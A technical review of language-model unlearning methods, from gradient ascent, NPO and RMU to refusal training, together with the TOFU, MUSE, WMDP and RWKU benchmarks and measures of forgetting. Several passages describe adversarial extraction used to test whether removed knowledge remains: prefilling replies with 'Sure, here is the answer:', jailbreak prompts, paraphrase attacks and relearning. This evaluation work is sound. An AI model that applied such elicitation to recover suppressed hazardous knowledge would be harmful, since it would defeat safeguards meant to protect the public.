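# Comparing Language Model Unlearning Methods: Forgetting, Retained Capability and Robustness

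## The task, the methods and the benchmarks

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge but keeps the rest of what it learned. The need for it has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They memorise some of this text, including personal details and copyrighted passages. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Some developers also want to remove knowledge that could help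 someone build a weapon.

Deleting the unwanted data and retraining from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every request to a large model, and outside auditors usually have no access to the training data (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025). Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model with a short round of further training. They differ in their training objectives, and they all risk damaging knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

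### What a method has to achieve

The original model is the model before unlearning, which still has the targeted knowledge. The forget set, written $D_f$, holds the examples or texts whose influence should be removed. The retain set, $D_r$, holds examples of knowledge the model should keep, and most methods also train the model on it during unlearning. The retrained model is produced by the same training as the original, but without the forget set. It serves as the ideal result when retraining is feasible.

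Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Xu and colleagues therefore call unlearning exact when the parameters it produces have the same probability distribution as those produced by retraining. Giving the same answers as a retrained model on a finite list of test questions is not enough. The methods below approximate the retrained model and do not guarantee exact unlearning. They can leave more of the targeted knowledge than retraining would (under-unlearning) or push the model further from the forget set than retraining would (over-unlearning).

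For many requests, the retrained model is not well defined. If a developer wants a model to lose everything it knows about a famous person, or a skill such as planning cyberattacks, nobody can list all the training documents that contributed. Qiu and colleagues call the first kind of request entity-level, and a request that names particular texts sample-level. In practice, researchers turn an entity-level request into a sample-level one by collecting or generating texts about the target and using them as the forget set. The model may still retain what it learned from documents outside that set.

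Nearly all the methods in current comparisons minimise a sum of two losses, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model moves away from the forget set, the retain loss $L_r$ falls as it performs better on the retain set, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the balance between them. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves the rest of the model unprotected, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the forget loss so little influence that the targeted knowledge may remain. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) puts a weight on each loss instead of using a single $\lambda$, but training depends mostly on the ratio between the weights, because the usual training algorithm, AdamW, is insensitive to the overall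 scale of the loss.

The retain loss comes in two common forms. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so the model keeps learning those examples. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the model's next-token predictions on retain examples close to those of the original model, whether or not those predictions were right. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines the same forget losses with each form, showing that a method's name often identifies its forget loss but not its retain loss.

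Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families by their forget loss: those that push the model's outputs away from the original, those that disrupt its internal representations, and those that train it to refuse.

### Pushing outputs away from the original

Write $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_0(y|x)$ for the same probability under the original model. Ordinary training raises $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ on the training data. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set by minimising

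$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ means the average over the forget set. It makes each forget answer less and less likely. The intuition is that running training backwards should undo it.

This loss has no lower bound, since a logarithm can fall without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a logistic-regression setting, the distance from the starting parameters therefore grows linearly with the number of steps. The gradient from a forget example does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting that example, so each further step moves the parameters about as far as the one before. The model may pass near the retrained model, but it does not stay there, and a language model ends up producing gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

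GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

It lowers the probability of forget answers while raising that of retain answers. The KL-regularised variant keeps the first term and replaces the second:

$$L_{\text{GA+KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

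The "KL" baseline lowers the probability of forget answers while keeping the model's predictions on retain text close to its original ones. KL divergence is not symmetric, and implementations differ in the order of its two arguments. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the order above, while *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, prints the reverse. Two papers that both report a "KL" baseline may therefore have used different losses.

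Neither retain term puts a floor under the forget loss. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. They treated each forget answer as the dispreferred half of a pair and dropped the preferred half, which leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

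NPO lowers the probability of each forget answer relative to the original model, and eases off as it succeeds. The easing shows up in the gradient, which is that of gradient ascent multiplied for each example by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p_\theta = p_0$, the weight is 1, and the two methods take the same step. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight drops towards zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues use, a 40-token answer whose tokens have each become a third as likely gets a weight of about 0.02. In the same logistic-regression setting, the distance travelled under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, so its benefit depends on $\beta$. Comparisons usually add one of the retain losses to NPO.

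SimNPO removes the original model from the formula:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x) - \delta\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\delta$ is an adjustable margin (which Fan and colleagues omit), and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SimNPO lowers the average per-token probability of a forget answer, and its effect weakens once that probability is low in absolute terms. It differs most from NPO when the original model assigns some forget answers a much higher per-token probability than others. NPO initially gives all forget answers the same weight, including those the original model found unlikely, whereas SimNPO gives more weight to the likelier ones from the first step.

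Two other methods in this family are designed to make the forgetting last. NPO+SAM adds sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters around which the forget loss is flat, so that small later changes to the model do not bring the knowledge back. NPO+IRM adds invariant risk minimisation, which looks for solutions that still work when the data change.

UNDIAL is not among Fan and colleagues' twelve, but it also works on the output probabilities. Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens (its logits) into probabilities, UNDIAL takes the original model's logits $z_0$, subtracts a constant $\beta$ from the score of the token that actually comes next in the forget text, and trains the model to match the result:

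$$L_{\text{UNDIAL}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_0 - \beta\,\mathbf{1}_{y})\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_\theta)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ marks the token to suppress, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The model learns to give the forget token a lower probability while keeping the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions. Subtracting 3 from the token's score cuts its odds by a factor of about 20, and subtracting 10 cuts them by a factor of about 22,000. The target distribution is fixed, so training has a definite endpoint. Like the other methods, UNDIAL is used with a retain loss.

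### Disrupting internal representations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns its input into a long list of numbers, its activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and trains on these. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original model, it minimises

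$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. On forget text the layer's activations move towards a meaningless vector, so the layers above receive something close to noise where they used to receive an encoding of the text. On retain text the activations stay where they were. Dorna and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two below it, which makes the choice of layer a setting that someone has to tune.

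RMU comes from the work behind the WMDP benchmark. One version of that paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), describes a closely related method, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), which moves the model's activations on hazardous text in a meaningful direction. CUT computes this direction by taking the activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" some topic and subtracting those for "You are an expert at" the same topic.

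The family also includes representation rerouting (RR), which lowers the cosine similarity between new and old activations, turning them away from their old direction without setting a new one. Two other members are RMU+LAT, which trains against an adversary that perturbs the activations, and tampering attack resistance (TAR), which uses meta-learning to prepare the model for attempts to retrain it.

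### Training refusals and substitute answers

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU tell the model what not to do and leave open what it does instead. Refusal methods supply the replacement. Maini and colleagues wrote 100 variants of "I don't know" and paired them with the forget questions. The likelihood version, which Dorna and colleagues call IdkNLL, is ordinary training on those pairs:

$$L_{\text{IdkNLL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)\big].$$

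Training on refusals makes a refusal the likely response to a question from the forget set. The loss does not include the old answer, which becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

The preference version, IdkDPO, includes both answers and so restores the half of DPO that NPO drops:

$$L_{\text{IdkDPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}{p_0(y_{\text{idk}}|x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)\right].$$

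It trains the model to favour the refusal over the old answer, with both probabilities measured against the original model. (Dorna and colleagues print a minus sign before the refusal term, which would make refusals less likely too. This looks like a misprint, and the sign above is the one in DPO itself.) Both versions normally add the ordinary training loss on the retain set. IDK+AP also adds an answer-preservation loss, which trains the model to favour the normal answer over the refusal on retain questions. Without some protection of this kind, a model can learn to refuse everything.

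AltPO, which Fan and colleagues do not classify, uses the IdkDPO loss but replaces $y_{\text{idk}}$ with $y_{\text{alt}}$, a plausible but different answer that the model itself generates. This trains the model to prefer invented facts to the true ones. For example, if the forget set lists an author's genre as historical fiction, the model might learn to answer "romance" instead.

ELM (erasing language memory, which Fan and colleagues expand as erasing via language modeling) also belongs with the refusals in their scheme. It trains the model to match the output probabilities of a reference model whose prompt starts with an added phrase such as "As a novice in bioweapons". The unlearned model then responds to hazardous prompts roughly as the reference model does when told to answer as a novice, but without needing that instruction.

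Grouping methods into families by mechanism does not show whether the knowledge is gone. Ren and colleagues instead group methods by intention. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and refusal training as attempts to suppress it, where the knowledge may remain in the model as long as it stays out of the output. They add that a growing body of work finds that the supposed removal methods behave much like suppression, so the label is a poor guide to what a given model still contains.

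Two older techniques in Lee and colleagues' comparison fit none of the three families and use no retain loss. Both begin by training the original model further on the forget set until it overfits, which produces a "reinforced" model with an exaggerated version of the unwanted knowledge. The task-vector method then takes the parameter change caused by this training and subtracts it from the original parameters. Lee and colleagues' version of Who's Harry Potter (WHP) does a similar subtraction on the next-token probabilities each time the model generates text, and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

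### Benchmarks that first teach the knowledge

An unlearning benchmark supplies material to forget (the forget set), material to keep and tests for both. TOFU, MUSE and LUME fine-tune an already trained model, training it further on the target material before unlearning begins, so the experimenter knows exactly where the knowledge came from. This also makes retraining practical, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, this time without the forget set.

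TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each, starting from assigned attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions. These attributes were needed to make the authors varied. In an early batch of 50 generated from a plain prompt, most authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often reused the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". After five passes of training on the finished set, Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, could answer most of the 4,000 questions.

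The task is then to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people) and remember the others. The forget and retain sets have the same format and similar content, so a method has to separate one invented biography from another. Maini and colleagues designed the task to mimic the case of a private individual who appears in a single web article, so it is less informative about people or books that appear throughout a model's training data.

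MUSE, the Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, uses real text in two separate tasks. For News, MUSE randomly splits BBC articles published after August 2023 into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a held-out set that the model never sees. The base model is Llama-2-7B, which was released before the articles appeared. For Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan-written wiki about the books, so the model should lose the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. The paper gives the size of the Books forget set as 3.3 million tokens in one place and 1.1 million in another. The base model is ICLM-7B, which was not originally trained on the novels. In both tasks, the original model is the base model fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together, and the retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned on the retain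 set alone. GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs from the texts so the benchmark can test for facts as well as exact wording.

Dorna and colleagues group LUME with TOFU and MUSE as benchmarks that first fine-tune a model on the knowledge to be unlearned. They say LUME covers sensitive material from novels, biographies and real-world figures. It therefore combines several kinds of forgetting that TOFU and MUSE keep separate.

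These benchmarks offer control, but Fan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a narrow body of text can weaken a model's general abilities before unlearning starts, which makes later damage harder to measure. Models may also store knowledge from a few recent passes over a small dataset differently from knowledge they encountered many times in their main training. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks in their own codebase may not reflect how models learn or unlearn in realistic settings.

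### Benchmarks on off-the-shelf models

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) and RWKU start from a released model and target information it learned in training. This is closer to the problem a developer would face, but it rules out comparison with a retrained model, because no one is going to repeat a large model's pretraining without text on a subject such as virology.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing dangerous facts would defeat the purpose, so the questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics. For example, a question might concern a laboratory technique that someone would need before engineering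 a virus. Dorna and colleagues report 3,668 questions, while one version of the original paper gives 4,157. Unlearning experiments use the biology and cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues tested chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Li and colleagues use the questions only for testing. For the forget set, they collected biology papers from the PubMed database and cybersecurity documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, so a method must generalise from texts about a field to questions about it. A method succeeds if the model's accuracy on the questions is near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

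They had assembled collections of harmless biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but found that CUT worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, since similar text tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. They settled on Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. Training this way therefore includes no examples of the harmless virology that the model should retain. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the domain papers as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, on the small model Phi-1.5B and on Zephyr-7B, one of the two models in the original paper.

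RWKU tests how well a model can be made to forget famous real people. It has no fixed forget set (the texts used for unlearning), so researchers must first produce their own, and this may explain part of any difference between two results. It measures what the model still recalls about each person, along with its reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency on other topics.

### Why comparison is hard

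Two results from MUSE show a difficulty in every comparison of unlearning methods. On the News task, Lee and colleagues ran gradient ascent with each of the two retain losses, using the same learning rate and batch size. They scored verbatim recall (how closely the model's continuation of a forget article matches the real one) and knowledge of the retain articles, both from 0 to 100.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget articles (lower means more forgotten) | Knowledge of retain articles (higher means more kept) |
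|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training loss on retain set (GradDiff) | 4.9 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term on retain set | 27.4 | 44.8 |

GradDiff forgot more, reproducing even less of the articles than a model retrained without them, but it lost half of what it should have kept. The KL variant kept about four-fifths but still reproduced more of the articles than the retrained model. A publisher pressing a copyright claim would probably choose the GradDiff model, while a company that has to keep selling the product would probably choose the KL variant. Each row shows only one operating point, the forgetting and retention that a method reaches at one choice of settings, and a different $\lambda$ could have changed either of them.

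## Choosing a measure of forgetting

The verbatim-recall scores in the MUSE comparison above count the words that a model's output shares with the original article. Researchers use about a dozen other measures of forgetting, and the choice of measure can change which method scores best. Some measures need only the questions and answers in the forget set, while others need a retrained model, text that the model has never seen, or a second model as a judge.

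### Scoring the original answer

The most direct measure is answer probability, the $p_\theta(y|x)$ of the loss formulas above, computed on the forget set. Papers usually average it per token so that long answers do not score lower because of their length. Perplexity is the inverse of this average. Gradient ascent and NPO lower answer probability during training, so it is a weak test of them. A low value confirms that the training worked on that sentence, but the model may still give a high probability to the same fact in other words. Dorna and colleagues therefore also compute paraphrased probability, the probability of a reworded answer.

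ROUGE compares the text a model writes with a reference answer. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both, and expresses its length as a share of the reference, of the model's answer, or of a mix of the two. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the reference answer "The capital of France is Paris". The correct reply "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores only 0.17, while the false reply "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. The correct reply scores so low partly because differences in capitalization and the comma prevent some words from matching. Ignoring them would raise its score to 0.5, still well below that of the false reply.

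A ROUGE score can therefore be low because the wording changed, or high because the answer repeats a sentence template without the fact. Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's long, descriptive answers are especially prone to the template problem. They also use a variant called jailbreak ROUGE, which begins the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" to elicit information the model might otherwise leave out.

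Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the question and all the true tokens before each one:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_{v}\, p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<k}) = y_k\big\}.$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's top choice is the true token $y_k$. Any fluent model gets many of these tokens right, because words like "the" and "of" are easy to guess from context. So a model that has forgotten every name and date in the forget set can still score fairly high.

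Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the shortest sufficient opening. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, took it from earlier work on extracting training data. In terms of the number of tokens shown, $k$, it is

$$\text{Extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\big\{k : f([x, y_{\le k}]) = y_{>k}\big\},$$

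where $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer, $y_{>k}$ is the rest, and $f$ is the model's continuation when it always picks the most likely next token. If a model completes a 20-token answer after seeing the first 5 tokens, it scores $1 - 5/20 = 0.75$. A model that produces the whole answer from the question alone scores 1, and one that gets even the last token wrong scores 0. (Both Wang and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues print the opening as $y^{<k}$ and the remainder as $y^{>k}$, which leaves token $k$ out of both.)

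Under this formula, extraction strength depends only on where the model's last mistake falls. The continuation matches if every remaining token is the model's top choice, so the shortest sufficient opening ends at the last token the model would get wrong. If a model makes one mistake in a 20-token answer, its exact memorization is 0.95 wherever the mistake is, but its extraction strength is 0.75 if the mistake is at token 5 and 0.05 if it is at token 19. A model that knows the fact but would end the sentence differently can therefore score close to zero. The score can also be too high when the fact comes early in the answer, because the opening then contains the fact and the model may need only ordinary fluency to finish the sentence.

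### Comparing with a wrong answer or a retrained model

A truth ratio compares the model's probability for a correct answer with its probability for a wrong one. Dorna and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Truth ratio} = \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{para}}|x)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{para}}|x) + p_\theta(y_{\text{pert}}|x)},$$

where $y_{\text{para}}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer and $y_{\text{pert}}$ is an incorrect answer with a similar structure. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the truth ratio is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means no preference.

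By their account, TOFU's own version divides the smaller probability by the larger, so the same model scores 0.33 and a model with no preference scores 1. A high truth ratio can therefore indicate knowledge of the fact in one paper and forgetting in another. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), for instance, treats values near 1 as strong forgetting. Both versions use only relative probabilities, so a model that now produces gibberish and assigns both answers very low probabilities can score like one that never learned the fact.

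TOFU's "forget quality" compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's across the whole forget set. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value is the goal, but it means only that the test found no clear difference. The test is more likely to miss a real difference when there are fewer questions. TOFU's 1 percent task has 40 forget questions and its 10 percent task has 400, so the same high p-value is weaker evidence of success on the smaller task.

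Membership inference tests for a different risk, that an outsider could identify which texts the model was trained on. The attacker gives each text a familiarity score based on the model's confidence and tries to separate the forget set from similar texts that were not in the training data. Common attacks compute this score differently. LOSS uses the model's average loss on the text, ZLib adjusts that loss for how easily the text compresses, and Min-K and Min-K++ focus on the tokens that were least likely under the model.

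The usual summary of a membership inference attack is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen forget text as more likely to have been trained on than a randomly chosen unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance. An AUC of 0.1 is as bad for privacy as 0.9, because the attacker can reverse the predictions. Over-unlearning exposes the forget set in this way, by making its texts score lower than texts the model was not trained on.

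The unseen texts are rarely a perfect match for the forget set, so even a retrained model may not score exactly 0.5. MUSE's privacy leakage score corrects for this by using the retrained model as the zero point:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.8 gets a score of 0.6 and one with an AUC of 0.1 gets −0.8. Both scores are bad, because only a score near zero is good.

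Forget quality and privacy leakage are the two measures here that directly penalise over-unlearning, but they are also the hardest to use because they require a retrained model for comparison. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), TOFU and MUSE are the only benchmarks that release one. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes that a developer who had a retrained model would have no need to unlearn. Both scores also normally come from unaltered forget-set material, so they do not show whether an adversarial prompt could still extract the information, a limit that *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* points out.

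### Judging the meaning of an answer

Multiple-choice accuracy avoids the problem of wording, because the model only has to pick an option. But it depends heavily on the wrong options, since a model can rule out implausible ones without knowing the answer. Accuracy can also fall because the model can no longer handle the format. On WMDP, accuracy should be compared with open answers, which the section on hazardous knowledge covers.

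An entailment score uses a separate classifier to test whether one sentence follows from another. The score is the share of forget questions on which the classifier finds this relation between the model's answer and the true one. Paraphrases that ROUGE would mark down can count as matches, but the result depends on which answer must follow from the other. "She writes novels" follows from "She writes historical novels", but not the reverse, so a vague answer can count as remembered in one direction and forgotten in the other. Some papers abbreviate this score to "ES", but others use "ES" for extraction strength, and Wang and colleagues also use it for early stopping.

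A general-purpose language model can do the same judging and also be given the question. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes this approach as less common than the classical measures but often more accurate. Singh and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the question, the true answer and the unlearned model's reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. If a model refused but still mentioned the key name, the judge counted the reply as correct. Six people checked 360 of the verdicts and largely agreed with them, but they saw each verdict before deciding, which may have influenced them. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model changed the scores by at most one point.

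Singh and colleagues combined the judge with a worst-case test. They wrote 100 forget questions about five historical events, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials, and had three small language models write 15 paraphrases of each question. They asked each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three questions and answers from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer. A fact counted as forgotten only if every attempt failed. Compared with asking each question once, this raised measured accuracy by 31 points for the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and by 43 points for a model unlearned with RMU.

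With so many attempts, a model is also more likely to guess correctly. A model that knows nothing would almost certainly answer a yes/no question correctly at least once, and TOFU has many such questions. For this reason, Singh and colleagues chose questions whose answers are specific names, dates and places.

The paper that introduced JensUn also applied the judge to RWKU, with nine paraphrases per question, and compared the results with ROUGE scores on the same benchmark. JensUn uses a bounded variant of KL divergence to train the model to answer "No idea". Rejection tuning is ordinary training on refusals.

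| Method | ROUGE on RWKU questions (lower means more forgotten) | Questions answered correctly in at least one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| JensUn | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 68.7 |
| Rejection tuning | 46.3 | 74.8 |

GradDiff is narrowly the best method by ROUGE, but JensUn is best by 16 points under the worst-case judge, where GradDiff still reveals more than a fifth of the answers. The other four methods rank the same on both measures. The comparison changes both the scoring and the number of attempts, so it does not show how much each contributes to the swap. It also favours JensUn, which its authors proposed. Still, a reader who saw only the ROUGE scores would conclude that GradDiff and JensUn had both removed nearly everything.

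### Testing the measures themselves

All these measures have plausible weaknesses, so it matters how often they go wrong in practice. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 of them on TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-3.2-1B, using two criteria.

Faithfulness is how well a measure separates models that learned the forget set from models that did not. The test uses 60 models, half with the knowledge and half without. Those with it learned it in one of three forms: the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or long biographies. Those without it trained on the retain set alone, on the retain set plus the forget questions with wrong answers, or on the retain set plus biographies of celebrities. The models also differed in learning rate (five values) and stopping point (two). The faithfulness score is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher on the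 measure than a randomly chosen model without it.

Robustness is whether a low score stays low after the model is changed. To test this, they used roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods. For each measure, they kept only the models that scored as unlearned on that measure and had lost no more than 20 percent of their utility, because a developer would rely on the measure in those cases. They then made two changes to these models.

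- Quantization stores the parameters with less precision, here 4 bits, to make a model cheaper to run. It adds no information, so a measure of remaining knowledge should not rise. The robustness score is the measure before quantization divided by the measure after, with a maximum of 1. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.)
- Relearning trains the model on the forget set again for one pass. Any model should improve, so the score divides the retrained model's gain by the unlearned model's gain, again with a maximum of 1. If the unlearned model gains twice as much, the score is 0.5, which suggests that it still had knowledge that the measure had missed.

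The scores were combined with harmonic means, which stay low if any component is low. This prevents a measure that always returns the same number, and is therefore perfectly robust but useless, from ranking well.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeats the test with 150 unlearned models and a stricter formula. The original formula penalises a measure only when its value rises too much. The stricter one also penalises a measure when its value falls after quantization, or rises less than the retrained model's during relearning. The last column of the table gives the paper's overall scores.

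| Measure | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall in the 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.875 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.782 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.542 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.782 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.209 |
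| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.786 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.737 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.456 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.438 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.774 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.767 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.677 |

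Extraction strength ranks first in both versions, but most of the ranking below it changes. Truth ratio is the most faithful measure in the original test, but its relearning score is only 0.43, which means that unlearned models gain more than twice as much from relearning as retrained ones do. Membership inference moves from the bottom of the table to the middle when the robustness formula and the set of models change. ROUGE falls from 0.70 to 0.46, almost entirely because of relearning.

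Lee, Kim and Jo added their own measure, the unlearning depth score, which reached 0.951. It copies the unlearned model's internal activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and checks whether the original model can still predict the answer from them. Running the same procedure on a retrained model sets the standard for complete removal. The score detects knowledge that never reaches the output, but it requires a retrained model and access to the unlearned model's internals.

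Wang and colleagues had already reached the same verdict on extraction strength by a different route. They compared it with perplexity, ROUGE-L, exact memorization and the KL divergence from the original model. Using Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, four unlearning methods and all three TOFU tasks, they computed each measure before and after four interventions:

- jailbreak prompts;
- probing, which tries to decode answers from the model's middle layers;
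- relearning;
- random replacement of 5 percent of the tokens in each text.

Interventions such as relearning and probing were expected to shift the values, but a good measure should still keep the models in roughly the same order. The study therefore looked for a high linear correlation between the values before and after each intervention. Relearning and probing disturbed the measures most, and extraction strength held up best under both. ROUGE was the least reliable under relearning.

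The main difference is that Wang and colleagues had no models whose knowledge they knew in advance. A high correlation shows that a measure is stable, but a stable measure can still be consistently wrong. Dorna and colleagues' faithfulness test addresses this problem. Their relearning test also compares each unlearned model with a retrained one, which Wang and colleagues avoided because retraining is expensive. The two groups also disagree about which interventions matter. Wang and colleagues give most weight to jailbreaks and probing, because these don't change the model's knowledge. Dorna and colleagues treated jailbreaking as a measure rather than an intervention, and dropped probing because nearly every measure got a perfect score on it. Both groups' tests favour extraction strength, and because the tests are so different, this agreement is decent evidence for it, at least on TOFU with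 small models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the faithfulness test to models that handle images as well as text.

Neither design fully separates a bad measure from a bad unlearning method. If knowledge comes back quickly after relearning, the measure may have missed it, or the method may have left it easy to relearn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope that averaging over methods and models reduces it.

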